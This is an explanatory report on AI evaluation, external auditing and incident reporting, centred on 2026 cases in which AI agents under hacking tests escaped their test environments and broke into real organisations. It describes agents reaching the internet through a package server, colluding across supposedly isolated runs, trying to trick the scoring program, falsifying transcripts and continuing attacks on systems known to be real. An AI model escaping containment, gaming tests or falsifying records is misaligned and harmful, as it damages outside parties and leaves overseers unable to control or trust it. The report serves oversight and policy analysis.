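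To guard against the suspicion that it wrote the file afterwards, a firm can also send a "hash" of each test report to the retailer or to a time-stamping service on the day it signs the report. A hash is a short code, computed from a document, that changes if anyone alters a single character. Under European law, a qualified electronic time stamp carries a presumption that the date is accurate and the data unaltered. The stamp can show that the report existed on that date, but not that the firm ran the test properly.

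### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was publicly known about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank. The project's website, AI Agent Index, lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of them had any published safety evaluation as agents.

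Certificates were much more common, and only five products had no compliance standard on record. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build their own agents, listed several compliance certifications and a penetration test by an outside firm, but Staufer and colleagues found no methods or results.

Only ten of the 30 products in the index gave users detailed records of the agent's actions, which limits how far anyone can rely on action logs. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a customer reached a usage limit. For many business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

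An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), examined 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. It found a published safety policy for 13 (19.4%) and external safety evaluations for six (9%). Half the products in the newer edition referred to a safety framework, but that isn't good evidence of improvement, because the newer edition changed its selection rules to focus on fewer, more prominent products, and large companies tend to publish more.

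Both editions cover what companies publish, which may be less than they have on file. For the newer edition, the researchers asked developers to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Both editions also leave out narrow customer-service agents, so neither gives a figure for products like the refund agent. Smaller suppliers might well publish even less, since few have a safety team or face much press attention.

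### Tools that check compliance or collect evidence

A small firm without a lawyer may turn to an online compliance checker, which asks about an AI system and produces a report on the firm's duties. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They ran six invented cases through the eight checkers that use questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The cases included a CV-screening system and an online shop's chatbot.

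The checkers covered classification best. Ten included the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, but each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the duties on risk management, documentation and security, appeared in only four or five. Article 12, on logging, and Article 15, on cybersecurity, appeared in four each. A firm could therefore learn that its CV-screening agent is high-risk without being told anything about testing it against attacks before sale.

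The researchers saw no checker that tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot-style checker classified a system as prohibited when the checker ran on one model and as high-risk when it ran on another. In another exchange, the checker changed its classification after the user objected. Two tools gave compliance scores that didn't necessarily reflect any measurement of the AI system. Tao and colleagues advise firms to use checkers for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance. A printed checker report in the refund agent's file would show little except that someone had asked about compliance.

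Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried a more promising approach, in which software collects the evidence while a developer trains a model. A compliance officer writes each requirement as a measurable rule with a threshold, explains the threshold, and links the rule to the risk behind it. The software then calculates the results, hashes the data and the trained model, and lists the software components used. If a result misses its threshold, the software can stop the training and open a repair item that stays on record.

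They tested this on a medical imaging system and a credit-scoring model, both high-risk uses. The credit-scoring trial used a public set of 1,000 loan records and five rules. The model passed four but failed the rule on age, with a ratio between age groups of 0.286 against a required minimum of 0.50. The researchers then adjusted the training to reduce differences between men and women, but the age problem and its repair item remained. Someone writing the report by hand might have described only the successful adjustment.

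The detail also helps a reader question the results. For gender, the results table gives a ratio of 0.818, just above the minimum of 0.80. But the paper also reports rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may come from different data or different stages of the work. An auditor could ask about the difference only because the record includes the underlying rates.

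This doesn't yet solve the refund agent's problem. The rules in the credit trial measured fairness and accuracy, not resistance to attack, and the system covers only the period before release. The lead author works for the company that makes the software, so an outside trial would be more convincing. The method should still be fairly easy to adapt to security testing. A firm could block release unless the agent made no payment to a new card in 3,000 attacks. A firm that rents its model would have to record the supplier's version number, because it has no weights to hash.

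### Whether paperwork replaces security

Many engineers suspect that this documentation takes time away from making the product safer, and some evidence supports them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that most teams treat compliance as a documentation exercise, separate from the code, so the evidence is six months old when an auditor asks for it. Tao and colleagues warn that as professional-looking compliance documents become easier to produce, auditors may find it harder to spot inaccuracies in them.

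In 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger that brought the aircraft down. They had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a formality.

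However, Haddon-Cave could reach that conclusion only because the safety case existed and showed which hazards its authors had left open and who had approved the work. Without records, the refund agent's developer could claim after the fraud that it had tested thoroughly, and neither the retailer nor a court could show otherwise. Records made at the time allow the retailer, a court and the developer's own staff to check that claim. The staff may find in May that nobody ever attacked the order notes.

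The objection is therefore sound for some documents but weak for others. A management certificate or a checker's report would probably look the same whether or not the refund agent could be tricked. A full log of 300 attacks would look different, because it would include every wrongful refund. The log also takes little effort to produce, since the test software can write it automatically. If the software firm has only a week before release, it should spend most of that time on the refund limits and the attacks, keep the raw results, and leave the polished summary until later.

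## Testing by independent outsiders

A company that tests its own agent chooses the attackers, sees the results first and may lose sales if they are bad. Hiring outsiders reduces that conflict of interest. But the company still supplies the model and the documents and sets the time limit, and these largely determine what the outsiders can find.

### When a developer must use outsiders

Most developers, including the firm that built the refund agent and the CV agent, are allowed to do their own testing. California's SB 53 doesn't require even the largest developers to hire outside assessors, whereas DORA requires some financial firms to use external testers.

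For the most capable models, the European Code of Practice requires outside evaluation of each systemic risk, on top of the company's own tests. It allows two exceptions:

- **Similarly safe model:** the company can show that the model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed.
- **No qualified evaluator:** the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

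Without the exception for failed searches, a shortage of testers could block every release, but companies could also abuse the exception. A company could offer three days of access and no right to publish, then report that no qualified testers had applied. The AI Office could detect this by asking to see the call for testers and the replies, so an honest company should keep both.

Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and the company must not control their conclusions. A tester that earns half its income from one developer would presumably not count as independent. It is less clear whether a single fee or free use of a model creates dependence.

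A company that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue that internal testing is enough. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who must do it, and the AI Act's recitals mention both internal and independent external testing. In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports, for example, that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

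Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in September 2024. Developers would have had to test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and obtain a conformity assessment, repeated after any significant change. The proposals paper allowed the developer itself, a third party or a public body to do the assessment, so the plan would not necessarily have required outside testing. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relies mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

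### Why access decides what a tester can find

The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it in technical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the tester learns about it | Main security cost |
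|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | The basics, such as its standing instructions, its tools and a list of safeguards | Low, though a version without refusals could help a dishonest tester plan an attack |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see how likely the model is to produce each word, view some internal signals and train it on new data | Tool settings, the company's test methods and the error rates of its filters | The tester could work out the model's size and parts of its design |
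| AL3, "white-box" | See and change the model's internal state, and retrain it towards any objective | The design of the scaffolding, full internal test reports and red-teaming transcripts | The tester might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

The researchers consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a large jump in ability. They would reserve AL3 mainly for a dramatic advance or a release that depends on the test result. They match the levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", but this is their own interpretation.

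Suppose a model issues a particular dangerous command once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester, who can only send messages and read the replies, has a 97% chance of not seeing it in 300 replies. A grey-box tester can also read the model's probabilities and calculate how likely the command is, but only if the tester has already thought of that command. White-box access, which lets a tester examine the model's internal state, also helps with backdoors, where a model behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger. A white-box tester may find signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger, which a black-box tester would have to guess.

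Outside testers are also limited by time. Charnock and colleagues report that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, well short of the 20 business days the Code now expects. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the version it sells differs from the one tested.

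Extra access is of little use to testers who lack the time to use it, such as when a company hands over hundreds of pages of internal results with a five-day deadline. Grey-box access can partly make up for a short deadline, because a tester who can read the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples.

The three levels are meant for tests of dangerous abilities, and different information matters in a hijacking test. An outsider testing the refund agent could do without the model's internal state but would need to know how the scaffolding handles text. Charnock and colleagues include the scaffolding's design only in the fullest level of disclosure. A tester without that information might never think to attack the order notes.

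### The AI Office's plans for evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026, and in October it published a report on the workshop. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field of risk, have the skills to test models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

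The experts generally welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops. A published score would help a company show that it had chosen its evaluator carefully, and would make it harder to claim that no qualified evaluator existed.

In January 2027 the office will hold another workshop, on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The office is asking what the evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay, and who should settle disputes about the scope of their work. It is also asking when a company may redact or delay their findings, and whether reports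 should state what is missing and whether that affects the conclusions.

The office may also consider cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators. Both are common in financial auditing, and they would suit this work too, because an evaluator who spends a year alongside a company's engineers may hope to be hired there.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviews show how much an outsider's conclusion depends on the evidence used to reach it.

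In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

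*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covered the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk in July had been low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would have concluded.

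This kind of agreement may not last. If the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to do much damage, that reason doesn't apply to a more capable model.

METR had far more access for its two November publications. Its staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It was examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so its work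 resembled an audit more than a security test.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again reached a mixed verdict. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but conceded in the private version that the overall figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public learned how close the estimate was only because an outsider had read both versions.

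According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

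Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Both points are reasonable, but the arrangement was limited because Anthropic could decide whether anyone else was able to test METR's conclusions, even though it did not control the conclusions themselves.

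Outside reviews don't always require heavy redaction. METR also examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The pace of a company's research is probably more valuable to competitors than the weaknesses in its monitoring.

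Outside review can also improve a company's own checks. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search for security incidents had missed. The set contained a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to a real system (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Anthropic has since formalised the arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices but kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The company says evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, and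 the AI Office's scoring system will have to account for such relationships.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on employees to explain what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

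OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

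The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can approve contact with an evaluator and still forbid employees to share certain documents or use certain channels. The public doesn't know exactly what the three shared or what OpenAI's rules allowed, so it can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

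The law offers staff only partial protection. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The European Code contains a similar commitment for workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. METR is a private organisation, so neither provision clearly covers a conversation with its staff. A contract between the developer and the evaluator could fill the gap by specifying which employees may speak, on which topics and through which channels.

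### The dispute over compulsory outside testing

Companies object to outside testing because it takes money and staff time, puts their secrets at risk, and requires qualified testers, who are in short supply. Staff time may matter more than money, because someone has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and having a single employee coordinate each evaluation. They also argue that because companies often volunteer for outside evaluations, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. This argument isn't very convincing, since companies have usually volunteered only limited access for a short time.

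A more serious objection is that outside testing could leak secrets. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and a list of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the model's weights on the developer's servers, giving testers temporary accounts, recording what they open, and having them read the most sensitive documents on site.

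Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and ran up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an accidentally exposed entry point. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. The incidents support the case for keeping sensitive material with the developer, but not for refusing evaluators access to it.

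These precautions protect secrets from the evaluator but don't determine what the public may read. A regulator could help by receiving the unredacted evidence in confidence. Anthropic's concern about competitors would then no longer justify withholding it from everyone outside the company except METR.

There is a shortage of testers. The AI Office selected only 20 organisations for its July workshop, and a team that is good at testing hacking ability may know nothing about biological weapons. The same few organisations also fill several roles. METR receives access and free model use from the companies it studies, and it gives technical assistance to the AI Office, which supervises those companies. A legal requirement for outside testing would attract more firms, but some might compete by being lenient with their clients. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial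 crisis, because the banks whose products they rated were paying them.

Another objection comes from people who want more scrutiny. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an auditor's approval could suggest more certainty than the evidence allows. Cotra wants the evidence to be open because safety standards can't develop from judgments that other researchers can't examine.

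That argument is much weaker for hijacking. One outsider can measure the refund agent's attack success rate, and another can repeat the test. The tester needs a working copy of the agent and its tools, but not the model's weights or the developer's research plans. Compulsory outside testing would therefore be easiest to justify for agents like this one, yet the Code requires it only for the most capable models.

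## Keeping tests contained and reporting incidents

Testing a model's hacking ability can harm people outside the test. The tester gives the model tools for running code, tells it to break into something, and switches off most of its safeguards so that the score reflects its full ability. Only the isolation around the test then protects everyone else's computers. In 2026 that isolation failed at several AI companies, and agents being tested broke into the live systems of outside organisations.

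| Company | When | What it was testing | Outside systems reached | Company's public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | Whether two models could find and exploit software flaws | Hugging Face's production systems, and customers' accounts on other services | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Whether three models could break into practice networks | Three organisations | 30 July |
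| Google | May | Whether Gemini could do the same | Three companies | 18 September |

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package server, and on 8 July some of them reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

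Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found the connection to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while investigating an alert about its internal systems. California alleges in its suit that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and that account may differ from this one mainly in emphasis.

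OpenAI's own timeline shows three earlier chances to intervene:

- By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. OpenAI took the server offline and removed the password that the agents shared, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

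The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. It also says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating with one another. A claimant would probably rely more on the 5 July discovery than on the attack itself, because by then the company had written evidence that its agents could defeat its controls.

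METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and began looking for ways to trick the program that scored the test. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how that program worked.

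Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Investigators therefore need a second record that the agents can't alter, such as network logs stored on a separate system.

METR's investigation did not cover the incidents in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from the cases it notes. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

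### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, had ended in break-ins, at three organisations. A reviewer who read only a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed all six.

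The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the environment. Anthropic's instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live, so the models didn't have to escape the environment to get online.

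In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It continued the attack even after concluding in its written reasoning that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. A newer research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this last case cautiously encouraging, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

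The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, three months before the review. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

Google's incident involved the same testing firm, Irregular, and much the same mistake. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise, but the name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by accident, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google says that Gemini caused no damage, that it stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the episode was not a case of misalignment. Kerns (2026) notes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google confirmed the break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

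A testing firm that works for several developers can repeat the same configuration error at each of them. Two simple precautions would have helped here. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as ".test", which no real company can register, so a fictional company should use one. Before each run, someone can also try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet would have helped find the problem sooner.

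OpenAI's problem was harder. It had closed the direct route, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a service that OpenAI had deliberately left available. Checking for an open connection before the run would not have caught that flaw.

### Australia's guidance on test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate appears to have been the first government agency to publish guidance on this problem. It issued a short notice about the OpenAI incident on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) and published the guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), on 12 November. The guidance covers tests of hacking ability and of agents meant for cyber defence, especially where the agent can run code, use credentials or reach a network, or where the tester has reduced the agent's safeguards. It is mainly for the senior people who authorise such tests, and it doesn't cover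 agents already in live use.

The agency recommends threat modelling, which here means working out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. At OpenAI, this would have had to start with the package server, because it was one of the few things the agents could reach. A team that saw the server only as a source of software could easily have left it out.

Testers should also keep permissions narrow and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same password for the package server, so revoking it for one suspicious agent would have revoked it for all of them. Separate credentials that expired after each run would have made the agents easier to tell apart and cut off. Such credentials would have helped Anthropic and Google much less, because their models used the victims' passwords.

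The guidance tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate the system or stop the test. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could apparently have stopped the run, but they decided they didn't need to. A useful drill would therefore also test whether the person on call feels free to stop an expensive run when a realistic but ambiguous alert arrives partway through.

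The agency also asks for monitoring, human oversight and an incident response plan, and wants organisations to use what they learn in later tests. Monitoring has to be quick to be useful. Anthropic's transcripts contained the evidence all along, but nobody read the relevant ones until July.

Finally, the agency warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In Anthropic's case, the prompt described a network that didn't exist, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. Still, Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But tests of full ability leave out such safeguards, and among tens of thousands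 of agents, some could still attack even after a hundredfold reduction.

The guidance is only advice, but a claimant could cite it against a company that loses control of a test after November 2026.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its changes in stages. In August it adopted a rule requiring staff to halt a flagged process unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, because the alert was genuine.

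In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. The company had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These findings are a good sign about the testing, but they also suggest that the next model may find something these models missed.

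OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. It also reports that OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

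OpenAI's measures are more specific than the Australian guidance about isolation and speed. The agency recommends a tested shutdown, and OpenAI gives a time for one. But the 35 seconds start when the order to halt is given, and people may need up to 30 minutes to decide whether to give it. Agents can do a lot in that time, so the automatic stop is probably the more important safeguard, provided the monitoring detects the connection.

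Both documents also say that no single barrier is enough. For example, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September despite the August changes. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because models become harder to predict with each new level of ability. The proposal would require evidence earlier than most of the rules do, since they focus on the decision to release. The agents' first known attempts to get online happened during training, in May.

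All of this is OpenAI's description of its own controls. Because it has published the numbers, a regulator can ask for the drill records behind the 35-second figure.

### Applying the European deadlines

Under the European Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due five days after the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Applied to the incidents, the rule gives these dates:

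| Incident | When the company knew | Five days later | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July | 25 July | OpenAI made one |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 24 July | 29 July | Anthropic's July account doesn't mention one |
| Google, three companies | Not stated in the September reports | Unknown | Not stated in the September reports |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | Unclear, possibly mid-September | Possibly about 19 September | None by late September |

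The date of awareness is disputable even for the Hugging Face incident. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its own servers. If that counted as a serious breach, the first report was due on 10 July, the day before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could reply that the damage was internal and that it had already taken the server offline.

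Counting a reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident is reasonable, since nobody can report what they don't know, but it gives later deadlines to companies that rarely read their transcripts. Anthropic had no deadline for its April break-in until July, and might never have had one if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted the review.

An even harder case involves RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. In May, its maintainers suspended new registrations because of what looked like malicious activity (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Four months later, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had flooded the library with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, the codes that give software access to a service. OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026,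 *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. Arguing that the task was harmless is a weak defence, because under the Code, what matters is the result of the model's involvement, whatever its instructions were. OpenAI has a better argument if the attempted theft failed and the disruption was brief. Its records will also have to show when it first recognised the link between its agents and RubyGems. If that was in May, it missed the deadline by months. If it learned from the researchers in September, the deadline fell after the AI Office had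 gained its enforcement powers.

Part of the uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the Act and the Code. The Code sets reporting deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and for other harms, such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the other harms but doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that broke into another firm and stole data would therefore have a duty to report it under the Code, but arguably not under the Act.

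Lawyers and advisers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI was right to report it either way, because the AI Office can't warn other developers about a danger it hasn't heard of, and a company that waits for lawyers to agree on what counts as reportable will usually miss a five-day deadline.

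### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale. But the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model.

The Commission has a good textual argument that the duties apply before a model is released. Article 55 covers risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, and the word "developing" would add little if the duties began at sale. The Act's recitals also call for evaluations before a model first goes on the market, and for risk measures along its entire lifecycle. The purpose of the rules supports the same reading. Thieves can steal a model's weights before release, and an agent can attack a hospital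 during a test, so duties that began at release would come too late for both.

The opposing lawyers can also cite Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model makes a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares more broadly that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". A product law doesn't ordinarily govern something nobody has offered to anyone, and companies need to know in advance which rules can lead to a fine.

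The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of an AI system's intended purpose. An agent's accidental break-in at a real company hardly fits that description.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some support to the Commission's position, because it applies the company's risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. However, it is also meant to satisfy California's SB 53, which expressly covers internal use, so the wording may not be a concession about European law.

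The Commission's reading seems stronger for a model that a company is preparing to sell than for a prototype it will never release, because the required evaluations have to happen before release. If the courts accept that distinction, a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by not selling it. The legislators can hardly have wanted that, and they may need to amend the text to prevent it.

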